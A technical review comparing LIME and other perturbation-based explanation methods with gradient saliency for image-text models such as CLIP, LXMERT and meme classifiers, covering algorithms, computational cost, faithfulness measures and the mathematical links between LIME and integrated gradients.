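# LIME and other perturbation-based explanations of image-text models, compared with gradient saliency

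## How LIME and gradient saliency explain image-text classifiers

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It repeatedly hides parts of the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and demonstrated it separately on text and image classifiers. Gradient saliency is an older family of methods that also scores each part of the input, but it computes the scores from derivatives of the output with respect to the input or to features inside the network. LIME only requires running the model, usually a thousand times or more, while gradient saliency requires access to the model's internals but often only a single run.

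Many models take two kinds of input, or modalities, together: an image and a text. An explanation of such a model's output has to show how much, if at all, the output depended on the image. On VQA, a standard test made of questions about photographs, *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) reports 44.3% accuracy for a baseline that received only the question and 72.5% for its own model, which also received the photograph. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model used the photograph.

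### Dual encoders and fusion models

CLIP is the usual example of a dual encoder, a model that processes image and text separately and compares the results. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One network turns the image into a vector, and another turns the caption into a vector of the same length. The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between them, multiplied by a learned scale factor. To classify an image, a user writes one caption per class and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides each result by their sum.

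Suppose a photograph of a bus has a cosine of 0.30 with "a photo of a bus" and 0.25 with "a photo of a tram". Radford and colleagues multiplied the cosine by a scale factor, which they capped at 100. At the cap, the two scores are 30 and 25, and the softmax gives the bus a probability of 0.993. A small gap in cosine becomes near certainty, so anyone explaining the prediction has to choose whether to explain the cosine, the score or the probability. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the score before the softmax because a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

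LXMERT is a fusion model, which mixes image and text inside its layers. An object detector first finds 36 objects in the photograph and describes each by its position and a vector of 2,048 numbers. Nine layers then process the words of the question, while five separate layers process the objects. Five more layers exchange information between the two streams by cross-attention, a weighted averaging that adds features of the objects to each word's representation, and vice versa. The model then outputs a score for every candidate answer.

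If the caption stays the same, CLIP's text vector is constant, and only the image encoder's output changes the score. In LXMERT, by contrast, a change to either modality alters the computation for both. In both models, part of the output comes from the cross-modal interaction, which depends on image and text jointly, so the output is not just an image score plus a text score. Both models are old but still used to test explanation methods. *LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), for example, explains both as black boxes.

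### The LIME algorithm

Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a street, asked "What colour is the bus?", and answers "red". To explain the answer, LIME first divides the input into units, each of which it will either hide or keep whole. The units are words for text and normally superpixels for images. Superpixels are patches of neighbouring pixels of similar colour, found by a segmentation algorithm, which is quickshift in the standard image code. With LXMERT, the image units can instead be the 36 detected objects. This saves time, because hiding pixels means running the object detector again on every altered photograph.

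LIME then generates N masks. Each mask z is a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per unit, where 1 keeps the unit and 0 hides it. Ribeiro and colleagues randomly chose how many units to keep, then which ones. According to Garreau and Mardaoui's *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (2021), the image code uses a simpler method that keeps each superpixel with probability 1/2, independently of the rest.

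A hidden unit needs a fill value to replace it. The original paper greyed superpixels out, but the code by default fills each one with its own mean colour. This is a poor choice for the question about the bus, because the side of a red bus is still red when painted in its mean colour. More generally, Garreau and Mardaoui note that a superpixel important to the prediction can receive a coefficient near zero when its replacement is close to the original. For text, an implementation can delete the word or replace it with a mask token, a special symbol for a missing word. DIANNA, a Python library that wraps the original text code, requires a tokenizer that has such a symbol.

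The model then runs once on each of the N altered inputs, and each run yields a number f(xᵢ), for instance the score of "red". LIME weights every sample by its closeness to the original, using the kernel

π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

where D is a distance between the altered input and the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls off. The paper suggests cosine distance for text and ordinary Euclidean distance for images; the image code uses the cosine distance between the mask and a list of all ones, with a width of 0.25. Put into the formula above, that width gives a weight of 0.96 to a mask that hides a tenth of the units, 0.25 to one that hides half, and less than 0.001 to one that hides nine tenths.

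This distance depends only on how many units the mask hides, so a superpixel covering half the sky counts the same as one covering a wing mirror. *Low-level building blocks*, part of the documentation for the reimplementation visualime, warns that the measure is rough when segments differ much in size. It is rougher still when the input combines an image and text. With 60 superpixels and the question's five words, a mask that hides only the words has a cosine distance of 0.04 and a weight of about 0.98, so an input without its question counts as nearly identical to the original. Qin and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the distance within each modality before combining the two distances.

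What remains is a regression. The surrogate, the simple model that stands in for the complicated one near this input, is a linear function of the mask, and LIME chooses its coefficients w to minimise the weighted squared error:

Σᵢ π(zᵢ) × (f(xᵢ) − w₀ − w·zᵢ)²

with at most K coefficients different from zero. Finding the best K units exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues select K of them with the Lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refit those K by least squares. The default image code fits a ridge regression instead, which shrinks all coefficients a little and removes none. A large positive coefficient means that the output tended to be higher when the unit was present. The usual display highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

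Zhu, Cangelosi and colleagues (2023), in *LIPEx*, object that LIME needs a separate fit for every class, and that it fits an unbounded linear function to probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. The separate fits need no new runs of the model, because each run returns the scores of all answers. Explaining "blue" after "red" takes only a second regression. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves named two limits. First, some behaviour can't be explained in terms of units. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no single superpixel accounts for the label. Second, where the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will be faithful, though one can measure how well the surrogate fits the samples. Because LIME draws its masks at random, two explanations of the same prediction may also differ, a problem that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*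 (2019) discusses.

### Masking one modality or both

With an image-text input, one must choose whether to mask only the image, only the text, or units of both at once, a choice Ribeiro and colleagues did not have to make. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, masked only the image when explaining a captioning model. They masked the photograph at random, held the sentence so far constant, and recorded the probability of the next word. Qin and colleagues draw one mask over the units of all modalities together.

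LIME's coefficients mean different things depending on whether the masks cover only the image, only the text, or both. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a superpixel containing a bus and a particular word in the question are both present, and 0 otherwise. With the text fixed, hiding the superpixel changes the output from 1 to 0, so its coefficient is 1. With the image fixed, the word's coefficient is also 1. If masks cover both the superpixel and the word, with each of the four combinations equally likely and equally weighted, the best linear fit is −0.25 plus 0.5 for each one present.

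Suppose the model can answer "What colour is the red bus?" from either the word "red" or the bus in the image. Hiding the bus while keeping the text fixed then doesn't change the model's output.

| Masks cover | Coefficients if both units are needed | Coefficients if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | superpixel 1 | superpixel 0 |
| Text only | word 1 | word 0 |
| Both at once | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

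Masking only the image shows which parts of it matter given the text, and masking only the text shows which words matter given the image, but the two sets of scores don't add up to the classifier's output. If the output is 1 when a particular word and superpixel are both present and 0 otherwise, each gets a score of 1, for a total of 2. If either one is enough for an output of 1, both get 0. Masking words and superpixels together puts them on one scale, but a linear surrogate has no interaction term and spreads the interaction evenly over the units involved. The two cases therefore get identical coefficients and differ only in the intercept (−0.25 against 0.25), which explanations usually don't show. Joint masking also requires estimating more coefficients from the same number of model runs.

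### Gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

The plain gradient takes the idea of a local linear model literally. Simonyan and colleagues approximate the class score S near the image I₀ by its first-order Taylor expansion, whose coefficients are the derivatives

w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀

and take as the saliency of a pixel the largest absolute derivative across its three colour channels. Back-propagation, the procedure that networks use in training to compute derivatives layer by layer, delivers all of these in a single backward pass. The method requires a differentiable model and access to its weights. Words are discrete, so on the text side one differentiates with respect to the embedding, the vector that represents each word at the entrance to the network, and sums over its components. For LXMERT the same applies to the image: derivatives taken inside the model end at the 36 object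 vectors, and reaching the pixels would mean differentiating through the detector too.

The plain gradient can miss an input's importance because it measures only the effect of an infinitesimal change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The function rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and x gets no credit for the increase. The gradient is also nearly zero for the bus with probability 0.993, because the derivative of a softmax probability p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), here about 0.007. This is another reason to explain the score before the softmax.

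Integrated gradients repair this by adding up derivatives along a straight line from a baseline input x′, which represents the absence of information, to the actual input x. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

In the example, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives 1, the full change in output. In general, the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline for vision and an all-zero embedding for text, although the embedding corresponds to no actual word. In practice, a sum over m steps replaces the integral. They found 20 to 300 steps enough to approximate it within 5%, with up to 1,000 for a highly non-linear translation model. The method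 requires the same access to the model as the plain gradient.

Grad-CAM works further inside the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, whose layers produce feature maps, grids of numbers that each record where in the image some pattern occurs. For a score y and the feature maps Aᵏ of a late layer, Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over the Z positions of each map to get one weight per map, then adds the maps up with those weights and discards negative values:

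αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

The result is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells for the older networks in the paper. The score y can be any differentiable output, such as the score for an answer in visual question answering, a task to which Selvaraju and colleagues applied the method. Grad-CAM requires access to the activations and gradients of the chosen layer, and that layer must have a spatial layout. A text encoder has no such layout, so Grad-CAM explains only the image half of the input. Radford and colleagues trained eight versions of CLIP, five with convolutional image encoders and three with Vision Transformers. Vision Transformers cut the image into square patches, so the patch features must be arranged back into a grid before Grad-CAM can be applied. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues ran Grad-CAM on a Transformer version of CLIP in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability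 of Explainability Methods*, but they discarded the text encoder, so their results apply to CLIP's image encoder and not to its matching of captions.

### RISE and the Shapley value

Two other masking methods recur in the literature on image-text models. RISE, from Petsiuk and colleagues, dispenses with the surrogate. It multiplies the image by random masks and averages the masks, each weighted by the output it produced:

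S(λ) = (1 / (E(M) × N)) Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ)

Here λ is a pixel, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and E(M) is the chance that a mask keeps the pixel. A pixel scores highly if the output tends to be high when that pixel is visible. The masks start as 7 by 7 grids of random zeros and ones, which the method enlarges smoothly to the size of the image and shifts by a random amount. The method does not use a segmentation algorithm, so superpixel borders cannot cut an object in the wrong place.

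The Shapley value comes from the economic theory of cost sharing. The Shapley value of unit i is the average change in the model's output when i is revealed, taken over all n! orders in which the n units can be revealed one by one, starting from a fully hidden input. In the bus example, it gives 0.5 to the superpixel and 0.5 to the word, whether both are necessary or either suffices, which matches the joint version of LIME. The values always sum to the difference between the model's outputs on the full and the fully hidden input. Computing them exactly is infeasible for more than a few dozen units. Even one ordering takes n runs of the model, which, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, means 10,000 runs for a 100 by 100 image with pixels as units. Practical versions sample orderings or subsets of superpixels.

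### What an explanation costs

The computation a masking method needs is measured in forward passes, each of which is one run of the model on one input. LIME first segments the image, then needs N forward passes, and afterward fits a regression. N defaults to 1,000 in the Python code for images. The R version of the package, lime, uses 1,000 for images and 5,000 for text, and DIANNA also sets N to 5,000 when it calls the original text code.

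| Method | Access needed | Passes per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | weights, derivatives at the input | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Grad-CAM | activations and derivatives at one layer | 1 forward, 1 partial backward |
| Integrated gradients | weights, derivatives at the input | m forward and m backward, typically 20 to 300 |
| LIME | outputs only | N forward, by default 1,000 (images) or 5,000 (text) |
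| RISE | outputs only | 4,000 to 8,000 forward in the original experiments |
| Shapley value, sampled | outputs only | n forward for each ordering of n units |

Gradient methods can take a lot of computation. Kowsar and colleagues include a hybrid method that computes integrated gradients with 50 steps on each of 25 noisy copies of the image. This requires 1,250 forward and backward passes, more than LIME runs by default for an image.

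Passes translate poorly into seconds. How long one pass takes depends on the model: Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a random forest with 5,000 samples in under 3 seconds on a laptop in 2016, whereas one prediction of the Inception image network took around 10 minutes. The larger complication is batching. A graphics processor can run many inputs side by side, and until its capacity is full, a batch of B inputs takes far less than B times as long as a single one. If T(B) is the time for a batch, LIME takes about

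segmentation + (N / B) × T(B) + regression.

If, for illustration, one forward pass takes 10 milliseconds, a backward pass 20, and a batch of 100 forward passes 100, then a plain gradient takes 30 milliseconds and 1,000 masks take one second. The masks require 500 times as many passes but only about 33 times as much time. They suit batching well because no run depends on the result of another. The steps of integrated gradients are also independent, but a backward pass needs the intermediate activations in memory, which limits the batch size. The R package processes only 10 images at a time by default, so it loses much of the speedup from batching. Running time also depends on the model. With a fixed caption, CLIP has to encode the text only once for all 1,000 masked images, whereas LXMERT has to repeat its cross-modality layers for each image. If a paid interface charges per call, batching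 has no benefit and the number of passes is again the right measure.

### Measuring faithfulness and stability

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the output depends on, whether or not it looks sensible to a person. Petsiuk and colleagues' version of the deletion test checks this by removing units in order of claimed importance, running the model after each removal, and plotting the output against the fraction removed. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred image and restores units in order of importance, so a larger area is better.

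Suppose an image has five units, the model gives the answer "red" a probability of 0.90, and two explanations rank the units differently.

| Units removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Explanation B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Both curves end at the same point, because the order no longer matters once everything has been removed. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.33 for A and 0.62 for B, so A is more faithful. A related measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), is the average drop from the original output. The five drops for A are 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, which average 0.65; the average for B is 0.36. A higher AOPC is better in a deletion test. Researchers normalise AOPC in different ways, some counting the zero drop at the start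 and some stopping after the first few units, so values from different papers are seldom directly comparable. Values for text and images are also seldom directly comparable, because a question has five words and a photograph perhaps 60 superpixels, and the output without the question need not equal the output without the photograph.

On 1,000-class image recognition with the ResNet-50 network, Petsiuk and colleagues measured deletion areas of 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, and insertion areas of 0.727, 0.694 and 0.677 respectively. RISE did best on both, but it used 8,000 masks and LIME used 1,000, so its lead over LIME could be due to the method or to the extra masks. LIME and Grad-CAM scored almost the same on deletion, although LIME needed 1,000 passes and Grad-CAM needed only one forward and one partial backward pass. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports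 that spread-out maps score better on insertion and sharp maps score better on deletion, and links RISE's strength on insertion to this.

Stability is how closely repeated runs on the same input agree. Qin and colleagues measure it by Spearman's rank correlation between the importance scores of different runs, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With five units, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, whether they are the two most important units or the two least important. This measure is uninformative for the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which involve no random draw and so give the same result every time they run on the same input. Kowsar and colleagues therefore use sensitivity instead, the largest change in the explanation under a small change in the input. Average rank is a poor guide to sensitivity. On a Vision Transformer,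 Grad-CAM and the 1,250-pass hybrid tied in average rank over six measures, but Grad-CAM's sensitivity was 0.40 and the hybrid's 0.15, where lower is more stable.

### Masked inputs are unlike the training data

A known weakness of all masking methods is that they can produce images unlike any in the model's training data. When half the patches of a street scene are greyed out, the output may reflect the strangeness of the input more than the absence of the bus. Petsiuk and colleagues describe how revealing an oval region on a plain canvas can lead a classifier to predict a balloon. To reduce this problem, they start the insertion test from a blurred image. For the deletion test they use a constant colour instead, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings.

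By default, LIME samples mostly far from the original image, even though its explanations are called local. If each of 60 superpixels is hidden with probability 1/2, fewer than one mask in 10,000 hides a quarter of them or less. A run of 1,000 masks will normally include none that hide so few, and the kernel can only reweight the samples that exist. Zhu and colleagues recall that this reliance on distant samples also makes deliberate deception possible, since a model can behave differently on inputs that look masked.

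How much the masks distort an explanation should depend on how the model was trained. Radford and colleagues altered CLIP's training images only by random cropping, so grey patches and missing words are unlike its training data. Tan and Bansal pre-trained LXMERT with 15% of the words masked and 15% of the object vectors set to zero. Its training therefore included the kind of gaps that LIME produces when the units are words and objects, though LIME hides far more of them at once, half rather than 15%. Integrated gradients also runs the model on altered inputs. With a black baseline, these are darkened copies of the photograph, and for text they are points between embeddings that correspond to no words. Only the plain gradient and Grad-CAM use just the original input.

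The same doubt applies to the deletion, insertion and AOPC tests, which all run the model on altered inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that when such a test gives a bad result, we cannot tell whether the cause is the unnatural input, a faulty model or a faulty explanation. *Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion to insertion for this reason, since deletion starts from the real image and its first steps stay close to it. The tests are also biased towards masking methods. LIME fits its surrogate to outputs on images with hidden superpixels, so a deletion test that hides superpixels with the same fill value scores LIME on the kind of input it was fitted to, whereas a gradient map is computed without such images.

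## Meme classifiers explained one modality at a time

The simplest way to apply LIME to an image-text model is to run it twice, once hiding superpixels with the caption fixed and once hiding words with the picture fixed. *DIME* (2022) also does this, after separating out the cross-modal interaction. Several early applications explained classifiers of memes, pictures with a short text printed over them. These classifiers were meant to predict whether a meme was harmful or what emotion it expressed.

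### A politician's face in HarMeme

In *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets*, Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) introduced HarMeme, a dataset of 3,544 memes about COVID-19 that annotators sorted into very harmful, partially harmful and harmless. The researchers tested ten models and judged the best to be VisualBERT, a fusion model that processes words and image features together in one stack of layers. With three classes, it reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always choosing the most common class.

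Pramanick and colleagues then ran LIME on two memes from the test set. Annotators had labelled the first very harmful, and VisualBERT gave it the same label, with probabilities of 0.651 for very harmful, 0.260 for partially harmful and 0.089 for harmless. LIME highlighted Donald Trump's face in the picture and gave large weights to the words "CORONA" and "MASK" in the text. The second meme was harmless, but VisualBERT classified it as very harmful, and LIME again highlighted Trump's face. The researchers found that the dataset contained many memes with Trump's picture, most of them labelled "very harmful". They concluded that the model had learned to associate his face with harm, regardless of the meme's meaning.

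LIME was useful here because two explanations suggested that the model used a shortcut, and the data supported this. The study did not test the shortcut directly by replacing the face in many memes and counting how often the prediction changed. The evidence from the text is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper presents the weights of "CORONA" and "MASK" as support for its list of the most characteristic words in each class. "Mask" heads the list for very harmful memes, but "corona" appears only on the list for harmless ones. The weight of "corona" may come from the rest of that one caption or from LIME's random sampling, and a single run isn't enough to determine which.

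### Sentiment in English and Bengali memes

Some of the same researchers used LIME on their own model, MHA-Meme, which classifies memes by sentiment. Pramanick, Akhtar and Chakraborty (2021), in *Exercise?*, applied it separately to the image and the text of one meme, which the model had correctly classified as positive with a probability of 0.683. LIME highlighted a smiling face and the words "SMILE" and "MORE". According to the paper, removing the two words drastically lowers the probability of "positive", but it gives no figure. The paper also compares the explanation with the model's attention weights, which set how much each word counts when the model combines them. "SMILE" had the largest weight. This match is weak support at best, because a word can have a large attention weight and little effect on the output. The model's macro-F1 for sentiment, an average over the classes of a score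 that combines precision and recall, was only 0.376, so one sensible explanation of a correct answer is little evidence of how the model handles most memes.

In MHA-Meme, the image features depend on the text as well as the picture, so they can change even when the picture is fixed. The model divides the picture into 49 regions and weights each by one minus its cosine similarity to a summary of the text, so regions that resemble the text count for less. Because deleting a word changes these weights, the word's LIME coefficient includes an indirect effect through the image, which is displayed as part of the word's own effect.

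Elahi, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Multimodal Sentiment Analysis on Bengali Memes*, ran LIME on an image-only network, DenseNet161, and a text-only network, BanglishBERT, but did not explain their combined model. DenseNet161 had a weighted F1 score of 0.70 and BanglishBERT had 0.66, while the best combined model reached 0.71. That model used ResNet50 for images instead of DenseNet161, so the image explanations describe a network that isn't part of it.

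For one of the six memes shown, the image network correctly predicted negative, but the text network and the combined model both predicted positive. LIME can show which words moved the text network towards "positive", but not, from these two runs, why the text outweighed the image in the combined model.

The combined model would have been easy to explain. Elahi and colleagues describe passing the features from each network through a linear layer with 20 outputs, then joining the outputs and using a final linear layer to compute three class scores. They mention no non-linear step between these layers. If there is none, each score is exactly the sum of an image part and a text part, so explaining it with one LIME run per modality would not have missed any cross-modal interaction. This argument doesn't apply to VisualBERT and MHA-Meme, which mix the modalities before the final layers.

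The Bengali explanations illustrate why a picture alone can be insufficient. Two memes used the same picture, but one was labeled neutral and the other negative. LIME highlighted the same upper part of a person's head in both. The memes differ only in their captions, which an image-only network doesn't receive.

### Few examples and no measurements

These three studies show LIME explanations for nine memes in total. The only deletion check is the removal of "SMILE" and "MORE" in the MHA-Meme study, which gives no figure for it, and none of the studies reports a measure of stability or a running time. *Demystifying Hateful Content* (2025) has the same weakness. In its method, a large multimodal model writes an interpretation of the meme, and a classifier then receives both. LIME, applied to the words of the interpretation, gave large weights to "mentally" and "ill" for one meme, but the paper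 describes that meme's interpretation as highly inaccurate. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the classifier and still mislead a moderator about the meme.

Faithfulness tests of this kind already existed for text. *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024) compared methods on text-only classifiers by removing the tokens each method ranked as important. Removing LIME's top-ranked tokens changed the class probabilities more than removing those of integrated gradients. LIME also did better on most measures in a user study. Like other deletion tests, the removal test favours LIME to some extent, and the comparison did not cover images.

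*Small Cues, Big Consequences* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) provides 9,895 memes annotated for whether the decisive cue lies in the text, the image or both, which could help to check explanations in larger numbers. Comparing LIME's output with these annotations would test whether a classifier uses the cue that people consider decisive. It would not test faithfulness, because a classifier may depend on something else, as VisualBERT apparently depended on Trump's face.

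Explaining one meme with two LIME runs, one for the text and one for the image, takes 6,000 forward passes at the default sample sizes. Short captions need far fewer, since nine words have only 2⁹ = 512 possible masks, and running each mask once removes the sampling noise from the text explanation. This is impossible for an image with 60 superpixels, which has 2⁶⁰ possible masks.

### Whether the image or the text matters more

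Running LIME separately on the text and the image ranks the words and the superpixels in two separate lists, so it does not compare words with superpixels. Other researchers studied which modality matters more overall and reached opposite conclusions.

Hee, Lee and Chong (2022), in *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models*, used gradients. They trained two versions each of VisualBERT and ViLBERT, another fusion model, on Facebook's hateful memes dataset. For 500 test memes, they computed and normalised the gradients for each word and image region, then added them up within each modality. The image total was larger than the text total in all four models. Hee and colleagues call the difference slight, which is accurate for ViLBERT, but in both versions of VisualBERT the image total was more than twice the text total.

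They also caution that the models always receive 100 image regions, while the captions average 14 words. For the version of VisualBERT without extra image-text pre-training, dividing the totals by these counts gives about 0.21 per word and 0.08 per region, so the average word scores higher than the average region. The normalisation may also favour the image. If it scales each modality's list of gradients to length 1, which is one reading of the description, a sum over n units can't exceed √n. The ceiling would then be 3.7 for 14 words and 10 for 100 regions, regardless of what the model computed.

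The same study used integrated gradients to examine false alarms, much as the HarMeme study used LIME. In one false alarm, the harmless sentence "I ordered a dishwasher and they sent me a sandwich maker" was printed on a picture of a woman, and the words "dishwasher" and "sandwich" contributed strongly to the wrong prediction. Gradient methods, like LIME, can therefore suggest a learned bias, but the evidence in both studies consists of selected examples.

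*Understanding the Generalizability of Hateful Memes Detection Models Against COVID-19-related Hateful Memes*, by Guo, Vishwamitra and colleagues, compares gradients with a simple form of masking on the same three models. Across 1,340 hateful memes about COVID-19, the gradient-based importance of the image was on average about twice that of the text. When one modality was blanked out at a time, the models had F1 scores of 0.21, 0.09 and 0.03 with only the text, and 0, 0.02 and 0 with only the image. Text was therefore more useful for finding hateful memes, although the image had higher gradient-based importance. The models were poor detectors even with both inputs, with F1 scores from 0.05 to 0.33. F1 also measures correct detection, so a model could depend heavily on the image and still score poorly because its predictions were wrong.

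In *Text or Image?*, Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024) used Shapley values to study a classifier that joins features from RoBERTa, a text network, and ResNet, an image network. They roughly matched the number of image patches to the number of text tokens (14 tokens would give 16 patches), which largely removes the imbalance in the gradient study. The text's share of the attribution averaged 83%, but fell to 52% when they retrained the classifier with an automatically generated description of the picture added to the text.

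| Study | Model | Measure | Image share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hee and colleagues | ViLBERT, two versions | summed normalised gradients | 56% and 57% |
| Hee and colleagues | VisualBERT, two versions | summed normalised gradients | 72% and 67% |
| Guo and colleagues | MMBT, a further fusion model | gradient times input | 90% |
| Guo and colleagues | VisualBERT, two versions | gradient times input | 63% and 65% |
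| Aggarwal and colleagues | RoBERTa with ResNet | Shapley values | 17% |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | same, trained with image descriptions | Shapley values | 48% |

The percentages for the gradient studies follow from their published averages. The Shapley shares also need care, because the published formula adds positive and negative values before dividing, so opposite effects cancel. If two patches contribute +0.4 and −0.4, the image's total is zero even though both patches matter. If the text's total is 0.5 and the image's is −0.1, the text's share is 125%.

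For more direct evidence, Aggarwal and colleagues took 100 hateful memes showing well-known people and made harmless variants by either replacing the person in the picture or rewording the text. A classifier trained on the Facebook memes scored a macro-F1 of 0.75 on the reworded variants and 0.43 on those with a different person, so it responded better to changes in the text. The same kind of classifier trained on HarMeme scored almost the same on both, at 0.45 and 0.42.

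The gradient and Shapley studies disagree. Their use of different models can explain only part of the disagreement, because Guo and colleagues found a similar conflict within the same models. A gradient measures the response to a tiny change in a feature, whereas Shapley values and blanking measure the response to its removal. Replacing the picture gives better evidence of whether another picture would have changed the prediction. None of these studies computed gradients and Shapley values for the same model with the same units.

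### The caption is also in the picture

Memes complicate all of these masking experiments because the classifier usually receives the caption twice, as text that software has extracted and as words printed in the image. Deleting "MASK" from the text or greying it out in the image removes only one copy. If the model can use either copy, LIME may give the word a coefficient near zero in both the text run and the image run, even when the prediction depends on it.

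How much this matters depends on whether the image encoder can recognize printed text. When Guo and colleagues blanked out the text input, the models detected almost no hateful memes, even though the caption was still printed in the picture. The models apparently made little use of the printed words. The experiment was still lopsided, because blanking out the picture also removed the printed caption.

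By default, LIME hides a superpixel by filling it with its mean colour. If the segmentation algorithm turns a white letter into its own superpixel, the letter stays white and legible.

Newer classifiers still duplicate the caption. *MEMEWEAVER* (2026), a detector of sexist and misogynistic memes, sends the extracted text to one encoder and the complete picture, caption included, to another. Sharma and Patil's classifier locates printed text and drops the image patches that the text mostly covers, but only from the part of the model that matches words to regions, and only after CLIP has encoded the unaltered picture. The feature for the whole image can therefore still carry the caption.

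Other systems remove the text from the picture and fill the gap with generated background. *A Multimodal-Multitask Framework with Cross-modal Relation and Hierarchical Interactive Attention* (2025) does this before classifying memes, and *Beyond Meme Templates* (2025) does it before matching them by appearance. If a classifier was trained on such pictures, LIME can hide a word in the text without leaving a copy of it in the picture. If the classifier was trained on ordinary memes, removing the text from the picture changes its input, so LIME explains the prediction for the edited meme rather than the original.

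Another option is to treat a word and its printed copy in the image as one unit and hide both together. The same approach is needed for product photographs when software reads a brand name off the packaging and supplies it as text, because greying out the label leaves the name in the text input. This kind of unit spans both modalities, so it doesn't fit a procedure that always holds one of them fixed.

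## When LIME agrees with integrated gradients

Gradients and Shapley values disagreed about whether the image or the text matters more in memes. Mathematical analysis can show how much of such a disagreement comes from the methods themselves. For linear models, LIME and integrated gradients give the same explanation if they use the same fill value. For other models, one can often calculate how much the two explanations differ.

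### The limit of LIME's coefficients

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients for an image approach a fixed limit as the number of masks grows, and they derived a formula for that limit. It depends on the model, the image, the superpixels, the fill value and the kernel width.

The proof assumes that the model's output is bounded, as any probability or cosine is. It also leaves out the ridge penalty in the default code. The omission matters little, because the squared errors add up over 1,000 masks, while the penalty covers only about 100 coefficients.

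Without the penalty, the regression has the standard least-squares solution

w = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀWy

where each row of Z is a mask with an extra 1 for the intercept, W is a diagonal matrix of the weights, and y lists the outputs. Dividing ZᵀWZ and ZᵀWy by N turns their entries into averages over random masks, which settle at their expected values as N grows. The expected matrix is easy to invert. All superpixels have the same chance of being hidden, and the weight depends only on how many the mask hides, so the matrix contains just three different numbers.

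The resulting formula is long, but it becomes simple when the kernel is so wide that all masks count equally:

wⱼ = 2 × (E[f | j kept] − E[f])

Half the masks keep superpixel j, so this is the average output with j visible minus the average output with j hidden.

The argument uses only the masks, the weights and the bound on the output. It therefore also applies to masks over superpixels and words together, provided that each unit has an independent 50% chance of being kept and the distance treats all units alike.

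The theorem's bound is too loose to help in choosing N. For 60 superpixels, the default kernel and a probability as the output, it requires about 3 × 10⁴⁹ masks to bring the error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. In Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments on simple models, 1,000 masks were enough to get close to the limit.

### From linear models to integrated gradients

For a linear model f(x) = Σᵤ λᵤxᵤ, where u runs over the pixels, the limit is a sum over the pixels of each superpixel:

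wⱼ = Σᵤ λᵤ × (ξᵤ − ξ̄ᵤ), with u in superpixel j

Here ξ is the original image and ξ̄ is the same image with every superpixel replaced by its fill value. Hiding superpixel j lowers a linear model's output by exactly this amount, whatever else the mask hides. The surrogate therefore fits perfectly, and the kernel width makes no difference.

The formula also shows how the default mean-colour fill can hide an important superpixel. Within a superpixel, the differences between the pixels and their mean colour add up to zero, so if the model's λ is the same for all of these pixels, the superpixel's coefficient is zero, however large λ is.

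To extend the result to non-linear models, Garreau and Mardaoui replaced the model with a linear approximation between ξ and ξ̄. Instead of the plain gradient at ξ, which can be close to zero, they used the average gradient along the straight line between the two images. Putting this average gᵤ into the linear formula gives

wⱼ ≈ Σᵤ (ξᵤ − ξ̄ᵤ) × gᵤ

Suppose integrated gradients are computed with LIME's filled image as the baseline. If the model is close to linear between that image and the original, each LIME coefficient should be close to the sum of the integrated gradients of the pixels in its superpixel.

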